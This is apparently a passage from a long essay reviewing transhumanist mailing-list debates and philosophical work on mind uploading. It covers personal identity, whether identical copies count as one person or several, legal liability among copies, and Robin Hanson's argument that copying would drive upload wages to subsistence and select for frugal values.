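A hostile critic outside the movement argued that an identical pattern can't be necessary for survival, because people lose neurons throughout their lives and remain themselves. Parfit's overlapping chains allow for this loss, but Moravec's comparison of a person to a message does not, because he counted a significant change of wording as a new message. The critic also accused Moravec of confusing a thing with its representation. A printed sentence stands for a thought, and copying the sentence doesn't reproduce the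 thinking. That is true of print, but an upload would be a running process, so the critic would need to explain why such a process could only represent a mind.

Christofer Bullsmith made a related point on the list in June 2002. If you load your old programs onto a new machine, you can still play Pacman, but you have a new computer. To say that you survive uploading, you must claim to be the program. The philosopher Susan Schneider developed this objection in *Artificial You* (2019). She argued that a program is abstract, like an equation, while a person exists at a particular time and place and makes things happen. A person can therefore at most be something that runs a program.

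In his essay, Moravec wondered whether a person's future would feel the same if it existed only as mathematics, with nothing running it, but he declined to pursue the idea. By 2001, according to More, Moravec no longer cared about being uploaded, because he believed that every possible pattern already exists under some interpretation of any object. More called this view "suicidal in practice". He required a causal chain from each stage of a person to the next, which rules out Moravec's view because a pattern that exists only in mathematics has no causes.

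### Is the upload conscious?

Whether an upload has any experiences is a separate question from whether it is you. Broderick distinguished the two, saying that his doubts did not make him a sceptic like John Searle, whom he took to deny that a computer could ever be conscious. Clark tended to treat them together. He argued that because evolution selects only for behaviour, it would never have produced consciousness unless intelligent behaviour required it, so an intelligent upload must be conscious. But evolution had only neurons to work with, so consciousness might come with intelligence in brains and not in other machines.

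Chalmers has a better argument, which uses gradual replacement. Suppose that the artificial parts behave exactly like the neurons they replace. If the finished upload isn't conscious, the patient's consciousness either vanished at a single step or faded. It is hard to believe that replacing one neuron could end consciousness. If it faded, there was a time when the patient had lost, for example, all experience of colour but still sincerely described the colours of a sunset. Chalmers finds it implausible that someone whose mind is working normally could be so wrong about their own experience, and concludes that consciousness would probably remain throughout. People with a rare condition called Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see, so such mistakes are possible. However, their blindness affects their behaviour, causing them to bump into furniture, while Chalmers's patient would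 behave just as before.

Even if the argument that an upload would be conscious is sound, it doesn't follow that you would survive being uploaded. An exact twin would be as conscious as you are, but someone who killed you and spared the twin would still have killed you.

### How philosophers sorted the options

Chalmers divides theories of survival into three main groups. Biological theories require a living brain or organism, so destructive uploading would kill you. Psychological theories, such as Parfit's, require the right links between mental states and usually allow survival. Closest-continuer theories hold that you survive as whichever later being is most closely related to you, so an upload is you if the scan destroyed your brain and someone else if it didn't. In *Identity and the Copying of Minds*, Pruss (2006) states the psychological theory with a similar condition, that nobody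 made any other copies, which would make your survival depend on what other people do elsewhere.

Chalmers sees good arguments on both sides. If Dave's brain survives the scan, it seems obvious that the upload is not Dave, and it would be odd if destroying the brain turned the upload into him. The best reply in defence of uploading is Parfit's, that Dave survives as both the original and the upload. The argument for survival is that if Dave would survive the gradual replacement of his brain, he should also survive an instant scan. Chalmers thinks the best reply is that the intermediate stages of gradual replacement preserve Dave's identity, and an instant scan has no such stages. He leans towards survival and would happily accept gradual replacement, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan.

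Chalmers's colleagues are divided too. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that he cites, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teletransportation into new matter, and 31% thought the person dies. Supporters of psychological theories of personal identity chose survival by 67% to 22%, and supporters of biological theories chose death by 70% to 12%. The 2020 edition of the survey included a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, and 54% chose death and 27% survival. Fewer may have chosen survival for uploading than for teletransportation because a teletransported person still has a living brain, whereas surviving as an upload also depends on the emulation being conscious.

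Recent defenders of uploading have mostly come from the field of brain preservation. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, argued that preserving a brain and later uploading it would cure death. This requires the structure of the preserved brain to contain the pattern. In a 2025 survey of about 300 neuroscientists by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that a preserved brain could yield a successful emulation was around 40%. The respondents were judging whether the emulation would work, not whether the original person would survive.

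Perry, in *Contrastive Underdetermination Resolution*, starts from the position that science cannot resolve the copy problem. If he is right, each person has to decide whether to upload without knowing if they would survive, and what they risk depends on how long they would otherwise live. A 30-year-old with decades left who gives the pattern view a 30% chance of being right would be reckless to accept a destructive scan. A dying patient who gives it the same chance would give up only a few days. That is why the question was more pressing for cryonicists than for other people, and why Lorrey's challenge to upload "this instant" was harder than the choice most of them expected to face.

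Hanson argued that some people, though not necessarily everyone, should be willing to become uploads even if the process destroyed their brains, because an upload with only crude eyes and fingers could still find life worth living and earn money by writing novels or doing mathematics.

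## Are two copies one person or two?

After a destructive scan, only one being can claim to be the person who was scanned. But once the upload is running, anyone with a spare computer can start another copy from the same state. List members disagreed about how many people there would then be, even when the copies were exactly alike.

### Two programs in the same state

James Rogers compared identical uploads to two copies of Microsoft Word running on one computer. He argued that the copies are still two programs because the operating system gives each a signature based on its physical location. The signature means nothing to the program itself, but Rogers called it essentially the program's "self-awareness". He concluded that outside observers would regard an upload as equivalent to the original but not the same.

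Clark (1996) replied that two programs in exactly the same state are one program, which the computer runs inefficiently by doing every calculation twice. He didn't think location mattered, because a brain without senses can't detect where it is. An upload might think on thousands of computers around the world and care only about where his senses were. Clark also imagined two phonographs playing the same symphony in step, where destroying one wouldn't stop the music.

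Rogers chose a poor candidate for self-awareness, since only outsiders use the signature. But Clark's argument shows only that a copy couldn't tell which copy it was. Like two new coins from the same mint, the copies could pass every test for sameness and still be two. Someone could likewise say that the phonographs gave two performances, one of which has ended. An earlier reply in the thread had made the same objection to Clark's comparison of minds with the speed of racing cars, pointing out that each car has its own speed.

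Rogers and Clark disagreed about whether two copies are one person or two because Rogers counted people the way an engineer counts computers, while Clark counted them the way an engineer counts programs. The space shuttle, for example, ran the same flight program on four computers in sync during launch and landing, so that it could keep flying if one failed. An engineer could count four computers and one program without contradicting herself.

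### Dividing a computer in half

In July 1998 Hal Finney tried to show that even the number of computers can be unclear. He first asked Harvey Newstrom whether pausing an upload's program would kill him. Newstrom said it would be "killing me and then unkilling me". Finney then described a computer with two of every part. Newstrom said there would be two of him on it, and each would answer "Kill the other one!" if asked which one to switch off.

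Finney changed the design until it was hard to say whether there were two of anything. The full version, which Finney posted on 16 July, has four steps:

1. An upload runs on a computer whose wires and transistors are twice as wide as they need to be. Newstrom agreed that cutting them to half their width would kill nobody.
2. An engineer puts a divider down the middle of every part, with a switch that makes it conduct or insulate. When it conducts, the two halves form one wide circuit. When it insulates, they form two circuits that do the same thing in step.
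3. The engineer finds that the electrons travel lengthwise and never cross the divider, even when it conducts. Flipping the switch changes no electron's path.
4. She replaces the switch with a dial that raises the insulation smoothly from nothing to complete.

Finney asked whether one person could gradually become two, and whether anyone inside would notice. He saw no difference between one instance and two in perfect synchrony, so in his view no second person ever appeared.

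Newstrom replied the same day that the second person appears when the divider starts to insulate, just as one cell becomes two by dividing. He added that if the engineer made the divider conduct again, only one person would survive, probably a synthesis of the two. On the third step, he said that if the electrons never crossed, someone must already have divided the circuits and loaded the software twice.

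This last answer conflicts with the first step, where Newstrom agreed that trimming the wide computer would not kill anyone. In an ordinary wide wire the electrons also travel lengthwise, and few need to cross the middle. If that is enough to make two circuits, the wide computer contained two people from the start, and trimming it would have killed one of them.

He could have given a better answer by asking what would happen if something went wrong. If the left half of a wire breaks while the divider conducts, current from the right half can flow across and keep both sides going. If the divider insulates, the left side fails alone. So the switch affects what could happen to each half, even when it has no effect on what actually happens. By this test, there are two processes as soon as the halves can diverge. With the dial, there is no exact point at which one process becomes two, but the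 two ends still differ, just as a man can go bald without any one hair making the difference. It is odd, though, for the number of people to depend on a fault that never occurs.

Newstrom also argued that the halves couldn't stay in step, because they would have to take turns using a disk and only one of them could print each page. Early Ethernet had a similar problem. When two machines sent messages at the same moment, each waited a random time before trying again, but two perfectly synchronised copies would choose the same delay and collide again. Newstrom was right that copies sharing equipment would usually have to diverge or jam, but this practical difficulty doesn't answer Finney's question of how many people there would be if they did stay in step.

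Whether copies are one person or many matters if someone proposes to switch some of them off. In November 1998, on another mailing list, Jacques Mallah said that if 100 copies of you exist and he kills 50, you are 50% likely to be killed. Finney answered that if the copies are identical, you are still alive, because one consciousness was running in parallel on 100 brains. He imagined 100 computers linked by wires of variable resistance, and doubted that one mind could split at any particular resistance.

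Bostrom considered similar cases in "Quantity of Experience" (2006) and sided against Finney. He argued that two brains in identical states have two experiences. If they shared one, nobody could increase or reduce the total suffering in a universe big enough to contain every possible brain state. He also accepted that the number of experiences could be a fraction when the circuits are only partly separate. On his view, switching off 50 of Mallah's copies halves the amount of experience, though the remaining copies feel no change.

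Newstrom and another list member, Bryan Moss, discussed a case in which two copies with bodies face each other in a symmetrical room and want to move a table to one side. Each points to his left. Newstrom said the copies disagreed, because they were pointing at different walls. Moss (1998), in *Uploading v2.0*, asked how anyone knew the walls were different when both copies had identical data. If each copy pushed his edge of the table to his own left, the table would turn, and they would still have the same thoughts.

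But there would be two men in the room, because someone has to be pushing the other edge. The philosopher Max Black had made this point in 1952 with two identical iron spheres in an otherwise empty universe. Any description that fits one sphere also fits the other, but there are still two of them. So Moss was right that the copies' experiences needn't differ, and Newstrom was right to count two bodies.

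### Corbin and Newstrom on copies that differ

Copies in an ordinary room would soon see and remember different things. Newstrom raised the subject again in *The Copy Question* in 1999 and apologized to everyone, because it often led to flame wars. In June 2001 he and Lee Corbin argued about it for three days.

Corbin pointed out that a duplicate sitting next to you resembles you far more than you will resemble yourself tomorrow, and asked why people couldn't accept that the duplicate was them. Newstrom answered that resemblance didn't matter, and that "me" is the body he controls and feels. He can raise his own arm and expects to be able to raise it tomorrow, but he can't move the duplicate's. If the duplicate's body were also his, he would have to be paralysed in it. Since it moves, someone else must be controlling it.

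Corbin (2001) replied with a case in which the control test gives the wrong answer. You are tied up, watching a recording of yourself from a few hours ago. You can't move the arm on the screen, but the person on the screen was certainly you. Newstrom could say that you controlled the arm at the time, but this assumes that you were the person in the recording, which is what the test was supposed to establish.

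Corbin called his position the state view. He thought of a person as a program, and held that any system in a sufficiently similar state is that person, regardless of where it is or how it reached that state. This is a version of the pattern view that drops the causal link Max More required. Corbin claimed eight advantages for it, and the best concerned backups. If someone values a new backup as much as their own life, then on Newstrom's view the backup's value falls to zero a nanosecond later, when the two begin to differ. Corbin thought it should fall gradually.

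Corbin also imagined a teleporter that puts 1,000 copies of you into a closed box. Something kills 999 of them painlessly, and one walks out. Corbin said that you had simply survived, though some people would say that you had a one in 1,000 chance of surviving.

Newstrom objected that these were wishes, not evidence, and that it would be even more comforting to believe in a soul that jumped into the surviving body. He agreed with Corbin about what each copy would look like and think. But he pointed out that if you whisper to one copy, the other can't repeat what you said, and if one thinks of a number between one and a million, the other can't guess it. Newstrom argued that if parts of one person don't need to communicate, or even know about each other, everybody in the universe might as well be one cosmic mind.

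Corbin answered that he meant only sufficiently similar instances, so he and Newstrom remained two people. He also denied that the question had a straightforward scientific answer. He said that people choose some views because they like them, and that anyone who refused backups would start to doubt himself when all his neighbours had them. Newstrom asked whether Corbin would also agree to die if someone hired a cheap actor to replace him. No amount of peer pressure would persuade him if he really believed that he would die.

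Newstrom's objection is strongest against Corbin's reassurances. If people can choose what counts as "me", choosing a broad definition can't remove anything they had reason to fear under the narrow one. But no measurement could support either view over the other, because Newstrom and Corbin agreed about everything measurable.

### How similar is similar enough?

Corbin thought his view also made language simpler. Suppose A becomes B and C by copying. Corbin said that on Newstrom's view, B and C are each the same person as A but different people from each other. That is a contradiction if "the same person" means strict identity. Newstrom avoided it by saying that B and C are each a continuation of A. He compared them to two branches of a river, which both continue the river but not each other.

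But Corbin's similarity test has the same problem. If two states count as the same person when no more than ten years of experience separate them, then a woman at 20 is the same person as she is at 30, and at 30 she is the same person as at 40, but the 20-year-old and the 40-year-old are different people. Corbin thought it "really silly" to deny that people stay the same over time, so he would want to link the 20-year-old to the 40-year-old through the years between them. That brings back the chain of continuity he had rejected. It also links any two copies through their common past, so they would remain one person however different they became.

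Accepting degrees of identity avoids this contradiction. In *The Issue of Personal Identity* (1997), Joe Strout held that copies share an identity to a degree that shrinks as they diverge. In August 1998 Joe Jenkins described a space in which each point is one possible state of a universal computer, with a "fuzzy area of identity" for each person. Randall Randall objected that an identical copy of him would not be him, because he would go on living if the copy were killed. Degrees of similarity don't answer his objection, because he counted people by their bodies.

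Another reply to Corbin in June 2001 set a much stricter standard, under which a copy is not you once any measurement can find a difference. The sender's name is missing from the archive, but he was probably Eugen Leitl. The message ends with map coordinates in Munich, where Leitl lived, and mentions a simulated worm, which Leitl had proposed in 1999. Corbin's next message also refers to an earlier post by "Eugene".

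The author proposed testing the point with computers instead of people. Two identical machines with cameras and robot arms would start in the same state and assemble something. The experimenter would then stop both and compare their memories bit by bit. Noise in the cameras alone would almost certainly make the memories differ.

He still agreed with Corbin about the teleporter, as long as the 1,000 copies had no time to diverge. He also accepted backups, because a stored state that isn't running has no experiences to make it diverge. But his test can't fully define identity, since a measurement can also distinguish a man from himself a minute ago. He therefore defined a person as an object with a continuous path through space and time. Copying produces two such paths with a shared beginning, much like Newstrom's river.

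### Counting bodies, counting people and caring about the future

In January 1998 Nick Bostrom had written to another member, Wei Dai, that the existing notion of personal identity seemed "hopelessly vague and confused". He suggested using new terms for new meanings. The 2001 debate would have been clearer if its participants had kept three questions apart:

- How many bodies or running processes are there?
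- How many people are there?
- Whose future should each copy care about?

Newstrom's examples of whispering and guessing numbers show that there are two processes, which Corbin never denied. They show that there are two people only if each process counts as one person. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, the philosopher Walker (2011) puts the distinction in terms of types and tokens. The word "noon" contains four letter tokens but only two types, "n" and "o". On Walker's account, uploading loses the token but preserves the type, and both matter in survival.

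People had made the same mistake before the 2001 debate. Richard Kennaway surveyed theories of uploading in 1992 and found that they contradicted one another wildly. According to *Liberating Minds from Brains* (Goertzel 2002), one of the few points of agreement Kennaway found was that if the original survives, it and the duplicate are separate persons. His explanation was that neither experiences the other's thoughts or sensations. That can't be enough, because Corbin accepted the explanation and still counted one person.

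Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, doubted the agreement for another reason. He thought identical minds might have a psychic link, as some people claim identical twins do, perhaps through quantum effects. That reason is weak because quantum links can't carry messages and building a copy from a stored record wouldn't create one, so Corbin is a much better exception to Kennaway's rule.

Newstrom eventually suggested that he and Corbin agreed about the facts and differed only over names. Corbin rejected this because he thought philosophy should tell people what to do. He offered a test in which you enter a room and find a duplicate of yourself, made a few minutes ago and frozen in a block of ice, with ten million dollars in a briefcase on top. You can either let someone destroy the duplicate and the money, or agree to die, in which case the duplicate wakes up and gets the money.

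On Corbin's view, the second choice makes you rich but you lose a few minutes of memory, while on Newstrom's it kills you and makes someone else rich. So they disagreed about what to care about, not just about names. Parfit had already shown that the number of people needn't decide this, since what matters in survival can hold between you and someone who isn't identical to you. Someone could believe that he and his duplicate were two people and still willingly die for the duplicate if it shared nearly all his memories and plans.

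Corbin admitted that people don't expect to have their duplicates' experiences. If a torturer makes them choose between themselves and a duplicate, they say "torture him". However, a person who is about to be copied has reason to protect both future copies, because each will remember being him and neither will have a better claim to be him. If he chooses after the copying, he will usually favour the copy he is.

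### Who owns the house, and who pays the fine?

Copies would also need rules for property and blame. Mark Miller, a computer scientist whom Hanson thanked for earlier discussions, gave an interview titled "Creole Physics & the Credit Theory of Identity" in issue 10 of *Extropy*. Credit in the ordinary sense, including a bank account and a reputation, is one of the first things copies would have to divide. Hanson assumed for simplicity that the original would keep the painting, the spouse and the job, and the copy would start from scratch.

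That rule gives each copy a reason to claim to be the original. In 1997 one list member said you could tell whether you were the original or the copy by checking whether you stood on the square marked "source" or "destination". If he turned out to be the copy, and originals had an advantage, he would try to confuse all observers and "lie vigorously". He thought it better to negotiate a non-competition agreement with the duplicate immediately. Making the agreement before copying would be easier still, because the person doesn't yet favour either side.

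Responsibility for a crime is harder to divide among copies than property is. Hanson asked which copies the law should punish when one of them commits a crime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) distinguishes responsibility for past actions from concern for one's own future, although both seem at first to depend on identity. Newstrom's river analogy suggests one possible rule, that a copy is responsible only for crimes in its own past. If a man commits a murder and then copies himself, both copies have the murder in their past, just as poison upstream reaches both branches. If he copies himself first and one copy then commits the murder, only that copy has it in its past.

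Without a rule like this, a murderer could make a copy and leave the original to serve the sentence. But the river rule is hard to apply when the copying happens between the decision and the act. Suppose a man decides to kill his business partner and then copies himself. One copy commits the murder while the other is stuck in traffic. Both have the same intention, and only luck keeps the second from acting on it.

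Conscious Entities (2015), a philosophy blog, discusses an extreme case, a criminal robot called Crimbot. Its program fully determines what it does, so every copy would commit the same crime in the same circumstances. One might conclude that all the copies deserve punishment, even before they commit it. The blog argues against extending this to human beings, because nobody designed them and they have no distinct layer of software that can be separated from the body. An upload is an awkward case, since nobody designed its mind but it runs as software. Still, the argument would justify punishing almost anyone, because most people would probably commit a crime in some circumstances.

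In a footnote, Hanson offered a solution that avoids these questions. The law could hold all copies responsible for what any one of them does and punish by fine where possible. Copies who didn't want to depend on other copies' behaviour could buy insurance. He called the scheme viable, "though perhaps not optimal", and suggested a similar arrangement for loans to a family of copies. Business partners already accept something like this, since each can be liable for debts another runs up for the firm.

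Joint liability would help victims, who might find it impossible to prove which of 1,000 identical people had cheated them. But sharing a fine also makes it a weaker deterrent. If 1,000 copies split a $1 million fine equally, each pays $1,000, and a copy who gained $5,000 from the crime would still be $4,000 ahead. To deter him under Hanson's scheme, the family or its insurer, rather than the victim, would have to find out who did it and make him pay more.

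Copies who cared about each other as Corbin recommended would be less of a problem, because the offender would count the whole $1 million as his own loss. Even then, copies with the same temperament might all give in to the same temptation, which would be a problem for insurers because they rely on most customers not making claims at the same time. An insurer also can't serve a copy's prison sentence, though it can pay the copy's fine.

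## What would copying do to wages and values?

An upload who agrees to be copied creates a competitor for her own work. Hanson argued in 1994, from supply and demand alone, that this competition would push wages down to the lowest level that any capable upload would accept. He then argued that natural selection would also change values, because copying would favour uploads who accepted lower and lower wages, until most were willing to live on pay that almost nobody would take today.

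### The contract lawyer

Hanson returned to his example of the contract lawyer, who now runs as an upload. He supposed that she didn't care whether there were more people like her, and that someone else had offered to pay for a copy. The copy would have to find its own work, so she would ask whether its life would be worth living. Hanson thought she might agree to be copied if a lawyer's wage, plus interest on any money the copy started with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

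If lawyers earned well above the minimum, a copy could borrow the price of its new brain and body, repay the loan out of its wages and still be glad to exist. The lender might be the original or an investor who shared the risk, so even a lawyer with no savings could keep making copies.

Hanson then dropped the assumption that she was neutral. She might enjoy her copies' company but dislike competing with them, and these feelings affect the lowest expected income at which she would agree to another copy. As long as lawyers earned more than this minimum, she and her copies, who share her preferences, would keep agreeing to more copies. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so the wage falls until it reaches the minimum.

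Hanson gave no formula, but the stopping point fits in one line, with notation added here:

w = m + rC

Here w is the yearly wage at which copying stops, m is the lowest yearly income she would accept for a copy, r is the interest rate, and C is the price of the copy's brain and body. The minimum m covers electricity, repairs and any comforts she insists on. For simplicity, this assumes that the copy pays only interest and that its hardware never wears out.

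Suppose m is 10,000, r is 10% and C is 50,000. The interest is then 5,000 a year and the wage floor is 15,000. If lawyers earned 100,000 before uploads, a copy could pay her interest and have 95,000 left, far more than the 10,000 she requires, so copying begins. If the elasticity of demand is 1, clients spend the same total on contract law whatever a lawyer costs. When the wage has fallen to 15,000, that money employs about 6.7 times as many lawyers.

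The table starts with 1,000 lawyers and changes one number at a time.

| Case | Wage floor | Lawyers employed |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 15,000 | 6,667 |
| The price of a copy halves to 25,000 | 12,500 | 8,000 |
| Another upload accepts a minimum of 4,000 | 9,000 | 11,111 |
| Clients spend twice as much on contract law | 15,000 | 13,333 |

A human lawyer who won't work for 15,000 has to find another trade. So Hanson expected many lawyers to lose their work even as the total number of lawyers rose, and he expected a large fraction of working lawyers to be copies of one upload.

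He accepted that most uploads might refuse to think this way, but a few willing ones could supply the whole market, as long as there were enough of them that they couldn't conspire to keep wages high. If the elasticity of demand is 1, lawyers earn 100 million in total however many there are, so a copy family with a monopoly would gain nothing by growing, while competing families could each gain by taking the other's clients.

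### Could anything keep wages up?

List members attacked the argument in July 2000. In *Upload Economics*, Billy Brown (2000) objected that Hanson had considered only the supply of labour. Uploads would also buy things, Brown argued, and their spending would tend to hold wages up. Hanson replied that including this effect gave the same result, and referred Brown to his later growth model. The result is the same because extra spending creates work for more lawyers without raising their pay, as long as each new copy costs no more than the one before (see the last row of the table).

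A member who signed himself xgl thought falling wages were "at best a phase". He reasoned that if each additional mind produced more than it consumed, people would on average become richer. That can happen without raising wages. At the floor in the example, a copy produces 15,000 and lives on 10,000, and the remaining 5,000 goes to whoever lent the money for its hardware.

Brown also doubted that copying would be cheap. If uploads existed in 2000, he wrote, copying one would take a team of specialists weeks or months and cost millions of dollars. Hanson answered that scanning a brain would be hard, but that copying the resulting software onto another machine of the same kind would be easy. The machine would still cost money. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, copying begins only once a machine costs less than 900,000, because at higher prices the interest would leave the copy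 less than 10,000 of its 100,000 wage. Brown's point could delay the fall in wages, but it would prevent the fall only if hardware never became cheap.

Robert Bradbury, who argued with Hanson throughout that month, asked whether the cost of labour would fall to roughly the cost of the hardware and the energy to run it. Hanson said it would, once enough competitors had entered the market. Until then, a company with patents or other intellectual property could earn more. Bradbury's figure leaves out comforts, so it can be lower than the lawyer's minimum. Competition between existing uploads lowers the wage only to the least that any of them will accept. Hanson needed his argument about selection to explain why wages would fall further, to bare running costs.

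Bradbury also suggested that environmental campaigners might persuade people to prefer services from "real" people. Hanson called this crazy, arguing that nobody had solved other problems by persuading everyone to prefer disabled workers or workers from poor countries. He thought campaigning would hardly matter when a human cost $50,000 a year and an upload cost $500. Some customers pay extra for handmade furniture, but seldom a hundred times as much, and clients rarely care who drafted a contract.

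Hanson took the limits on what copies could do more seriously, and his 1994 article had listed several. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, so cleaners' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'. A fast upload could master the textbooks quickly, but people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues, who at first would be humans working at human speed. A large family of copies might also think too much alike to do well in creative trades. But Hanson thought thousands of identical lawyers would build a reputation more easily, since a client who had used one would know what to expect from the rest.

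These limits delay the fall in wages, and in some trades they might prevent it. An upload can train for a trade that no upload knows if the wage covers the cost of learning as well as her minimum. Only one copy needs to take the course. If training cost 1 million and a family then sold the labour of 100 trained copies, each copy would owe 10,000, or 1,000 a year at 10% interest. But a second family with the same skill could undercut the first until neither recovered its million, and families that foresaw this might not pay for the training. Hanson compared the problem to selling software, which costs a lot to write and almost nothing to duplicate. He thought some families might centralise decisions about how many copies to make, to keep their prices up. Such a family can hold its price above the floor only while no other family can do the work equally well.

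In a post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan accepted the main conclusion that if intelligent machines were cheap and nearly perfect substitutes for people, the wages of both would fall to subsistence. The argument depends mostly on those conditions. Some workers could still earn more in trades where clients need a human body, or a mind unlike the thousands already available.

### From Malthus to uploads

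In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population tends to grow until wages fall to subsistence. Since then both population and wages have risen enormously, so in July 1998 another list member dismissed overpopulation as a false alarm. Hanson replied that Malthus's assumptions had been reasonable for several thousand years but stopped being true just as he wrote, because wealth had begun to grow faster than population. With uploads, population could again grow faster than wealth, since a factory could produce new workers who needed no childhood or schooling.

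Damien Broderick asked if the result would depend on whether an upload needed an expensive supercomputer, a good home computer, or a brain the size of a grain of sand. Hanson answered that these differences would change the initial number of uploads and the hardware each one needed, but not the prediction of subsistence wages. The exact rate of population growth matters little once population can grow faster than wealth.

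Max More thought that growing wealth would inevitably slow population growth, as it has in rich countries. In the same discussion, Broderick summed up Hanson's usual answer by saying that if everyone except a few Catholics took a pill that made them immortal and sterile, the world would soon be full of Catholics. Hanson's own example in 1994 was the Hutterites, a religious group in North America who had averaged nine children per family for a century.

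Hanson's arithmetic works as long as children keep their parents' habits. If 1% of a population doubles every generation while the rest only replaces itself, that group becomes the majority after seven generations. This would take humans nearly two centuries, which gives descendants plenty of time to abandon those habits, but uploads who copy themselves once a year would need only seven years. Hanson's 2009 version of the argument, quoted in Econlib (2009), requires only that part of the population have a "heritable inclination" to double at least once a century. Caplan agreed with it for biological humans, with caveats.

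### Which values would copying favour?

Hanson thought copying would at first favour capable people who "value life even when life is hard". Few people who would make productive uploads are now willing to work for subsistence wages, so if values stayed as they are, wages would stop falling well above subsistence. But a person with unusually low demands could leave far more copies than anyone else, all sharing those demands. The typical upload would soon have the values of the few most extreme originals.

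Ability counts too, because the wage that matters is the wage per piece of work, not per hour. Suppose the lawyer who needs 15,000 a year competes with one who needs only 9,000. If both draft 100 contracts a year, the second can charge as little as 90 per contract, while the first has to charge at least 150. But if the first drafts 200 contracts a year, she can charge 75 and take all the business. So a frugal person could lose to a more able one with more expensive tastes.

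Investors would speed up the process by looking for people with the most extreme and pliable values, because such people would be most likely to repay their loans. Hanson also foresaw experiments in which someone altered an upload with the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, then restarted it from the same stored state to try something else. He did not recommend this, but thought someone would do it if it worked. He hoped the ordinary variety of human values would make it unnecessary.

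In the longer run, he expected the most numerous lines of copies to be those that earn the highest long-term return on everything they spend, because uploads can buy copies. An upload who is reluctant to copy herself falls behind. One who copies herself for the pleasure of having many copies gains in numbers for a while, but her line loses out later because she wastes money on copies that don't earn back their cost.

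Hanson did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible. He expected selection to remove only "frills", meaning consumption that doesn't contribute its share to long-term productivity. If an upload spends a tenth of her working day on breaks, and rest raises her output in the remaining hours by 15%, she produces 3.5% more than a colleague who never stops, and the breaks survive. If rest raises it by only 5%, she produces 5.5% less, and her line of copies will gradually lose ground to lines that take fewer breaks. An upload who took extra leisure just because she enjoyed it would be at the same disadvantage.

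Children would be a luxury in most cases. Early uploading technology probably couldn't create a baby's brain or model how a child's brain develops. Even when it could, a child would take many years to become productive, while an adult copy would be ready at once. Children might bring new ideas, but Hanson thought adults could supply these more cheaply. Evolution had made the desire for children strong, and he called it perhaps the hardest value to change, but selection among uploads would work against it. In 2006 he added that male uploads might far outnumber female ones, because employers would probably copy people at the highest levels of achievement, which men then dominated.

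Hanson also expected uploads to care less about losing a copy. Suppose a copy costs 50,000 and has one chance in ten of earning a million in a new business. Otherwise it runs out of money, and its landlord evicts it from its brain and body. A line that makes 100 copies spends 5 million and can expect to earn 10 million, but about 90 of the copies will end. Many people would refuse because they think of this as 90 deaths. Others would compare it to being too drunk at a party to remember it afterwards, and Hanson expected selection to favour these people.

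People who make that comparison hold something close to the pattern view, with the original as a recent backup. They would multiply whether or not the pattern view is true. Scott Alexander made this point in his 2016 Slate Star Codex review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*. He described Hanson's argument that ending a short-lived copy is not like death as "disquieting", but thought its truth was almost irrelevant, because some uploads would believe it and volunteer for the work, and the others would fall behind economically.

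A mind willing to lose a copy may still be unwilling to bet everything. Suppose a wager triples the stake half of the time and otherwise loses it. A line of copies that stakes all its wealth each time has less than one chance in a thousand of surviving ten rounds, while one that stakes a quarter of its wealth typically grows by about 6% a round. Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, cited a 1992 paper by Lawrence Blume and David Easley for the general result that asexual reproduction selects for investors who are patient, cautious about their total wealth and accurate in their beliefs. He contrasted these investors with the impatient, risk-taking young men of science fiction.

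### How well does the theory of selection fit?

Hanson took the general idea from the economists Hansson and Stuart (1990). *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* models a population that adjusts to its resources while natural selection acts on people's preferences. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximise biological fitness, and the population is the largest that the environment can sustain. People also follow the "golden rule" of saving, acting as if the welfare of every future generation counted as much as their own.

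*Natural selection and saving* (Collins 2013) supports Hanson's claim that selection needn't make people as poor as possible. Parents who consume everything leave nothing to keep their descendants alive, so selection favors saving. The paper's model even predicts that harsh environments will produce small populations with a strong taste for work and a lot of capital per person.

Collins points out, however, that people in rich Western countries save much less than the golden rule requires. This may mean that the model omits something important, such as risks that affect a whole population together. It may also mean that human preferences haven't caught up with modern conditions, which is how Hanson explained small families in Europe. An equilibrium model shows where selection leads given enough time. Hanson needed selection to work quickly, so he relied on the speed and accuracy of copying.

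Sexual reproduction also makes people less patient than copies would be. A child carries only half of a parent's genes, so selection should favour parents who value a benefit to the next generation about half as much as the same benefit to themselves. An exact copy inherits everything, so this reason for discounting disappears. Hanson's 1997 post attributes the factor of two to Hansson and Stuart, but that factor doesn't fit their golden rule, which gives every generation equal weight. He probably had in mind Alan Rogers's 1994 article on the evolution of patience, which he had cited in *Extropy*.

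### Would copies keep their values?

A copy begins with exactly its original's values, whereas a child may reject its parents' values. Hanson argued that ideas from outside the family would therefore interfere less with selection. But copies go on learning after they are made, and he also expected each upload in a family of a million to try hard to differ from the others, including in her values. His argument depends on some change of this kind, because selection can't produce workers more willing than the first uploads unless values vary, but if values vary too much, a willing worker's copies won't stay willing.

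Hanson's evidence that copies would vary was that identical twins who grow up together differ more than twins reared apart. That claim is weakly supported. Thomas Bouchard's 1990 Minnesota study found that separated twins were about as similar in personality as twins who had grown up together. Copies might still become different for other reasons, such as having different jobs, but Hanson had no data on minds that had lived for centuries.

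He suspected that very old uploads might go mad, or slowly lose the ability to learn, after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. A family could then train new workers only from backups made before that age. This limit would also slow the evolution of values. If an upload became more tolerant of hardship in her fifth century but her family had to restart from a backup made in her second, the change would be lost unless it happened again.

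Alexander pointed to a more direct threat to inherited values. Hanson's book allows for small "tweaks" to an upload's mind, such as suppressing sexual desire. Alexander thought employers would soon apply much stronger ones. Stimulants already help people concentrate, and an upload has no heart or liver for them to damage. An employer who controlled the brain's reward system could make a worker want only to finish her current task. Investors could then take anyone with the right skills and change their values, instead of searching for people with suitable ones. Wages would still fall, but employers would decide which values survived.

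Alexander also described how a taste for leisure could survive. One upload spends every day on holiday. Each morning a company makes 1,000 copies of her, which work for 24 hours and are then deleted. Every worker remembers a life of constant holidays, yet at any moment about 99.9% of the workforce is working. The holidays cost the company almost nothing, so there is little selection against the desire for them. The company does have to find people who will agree to be the copies.

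### Could the law limit copying?

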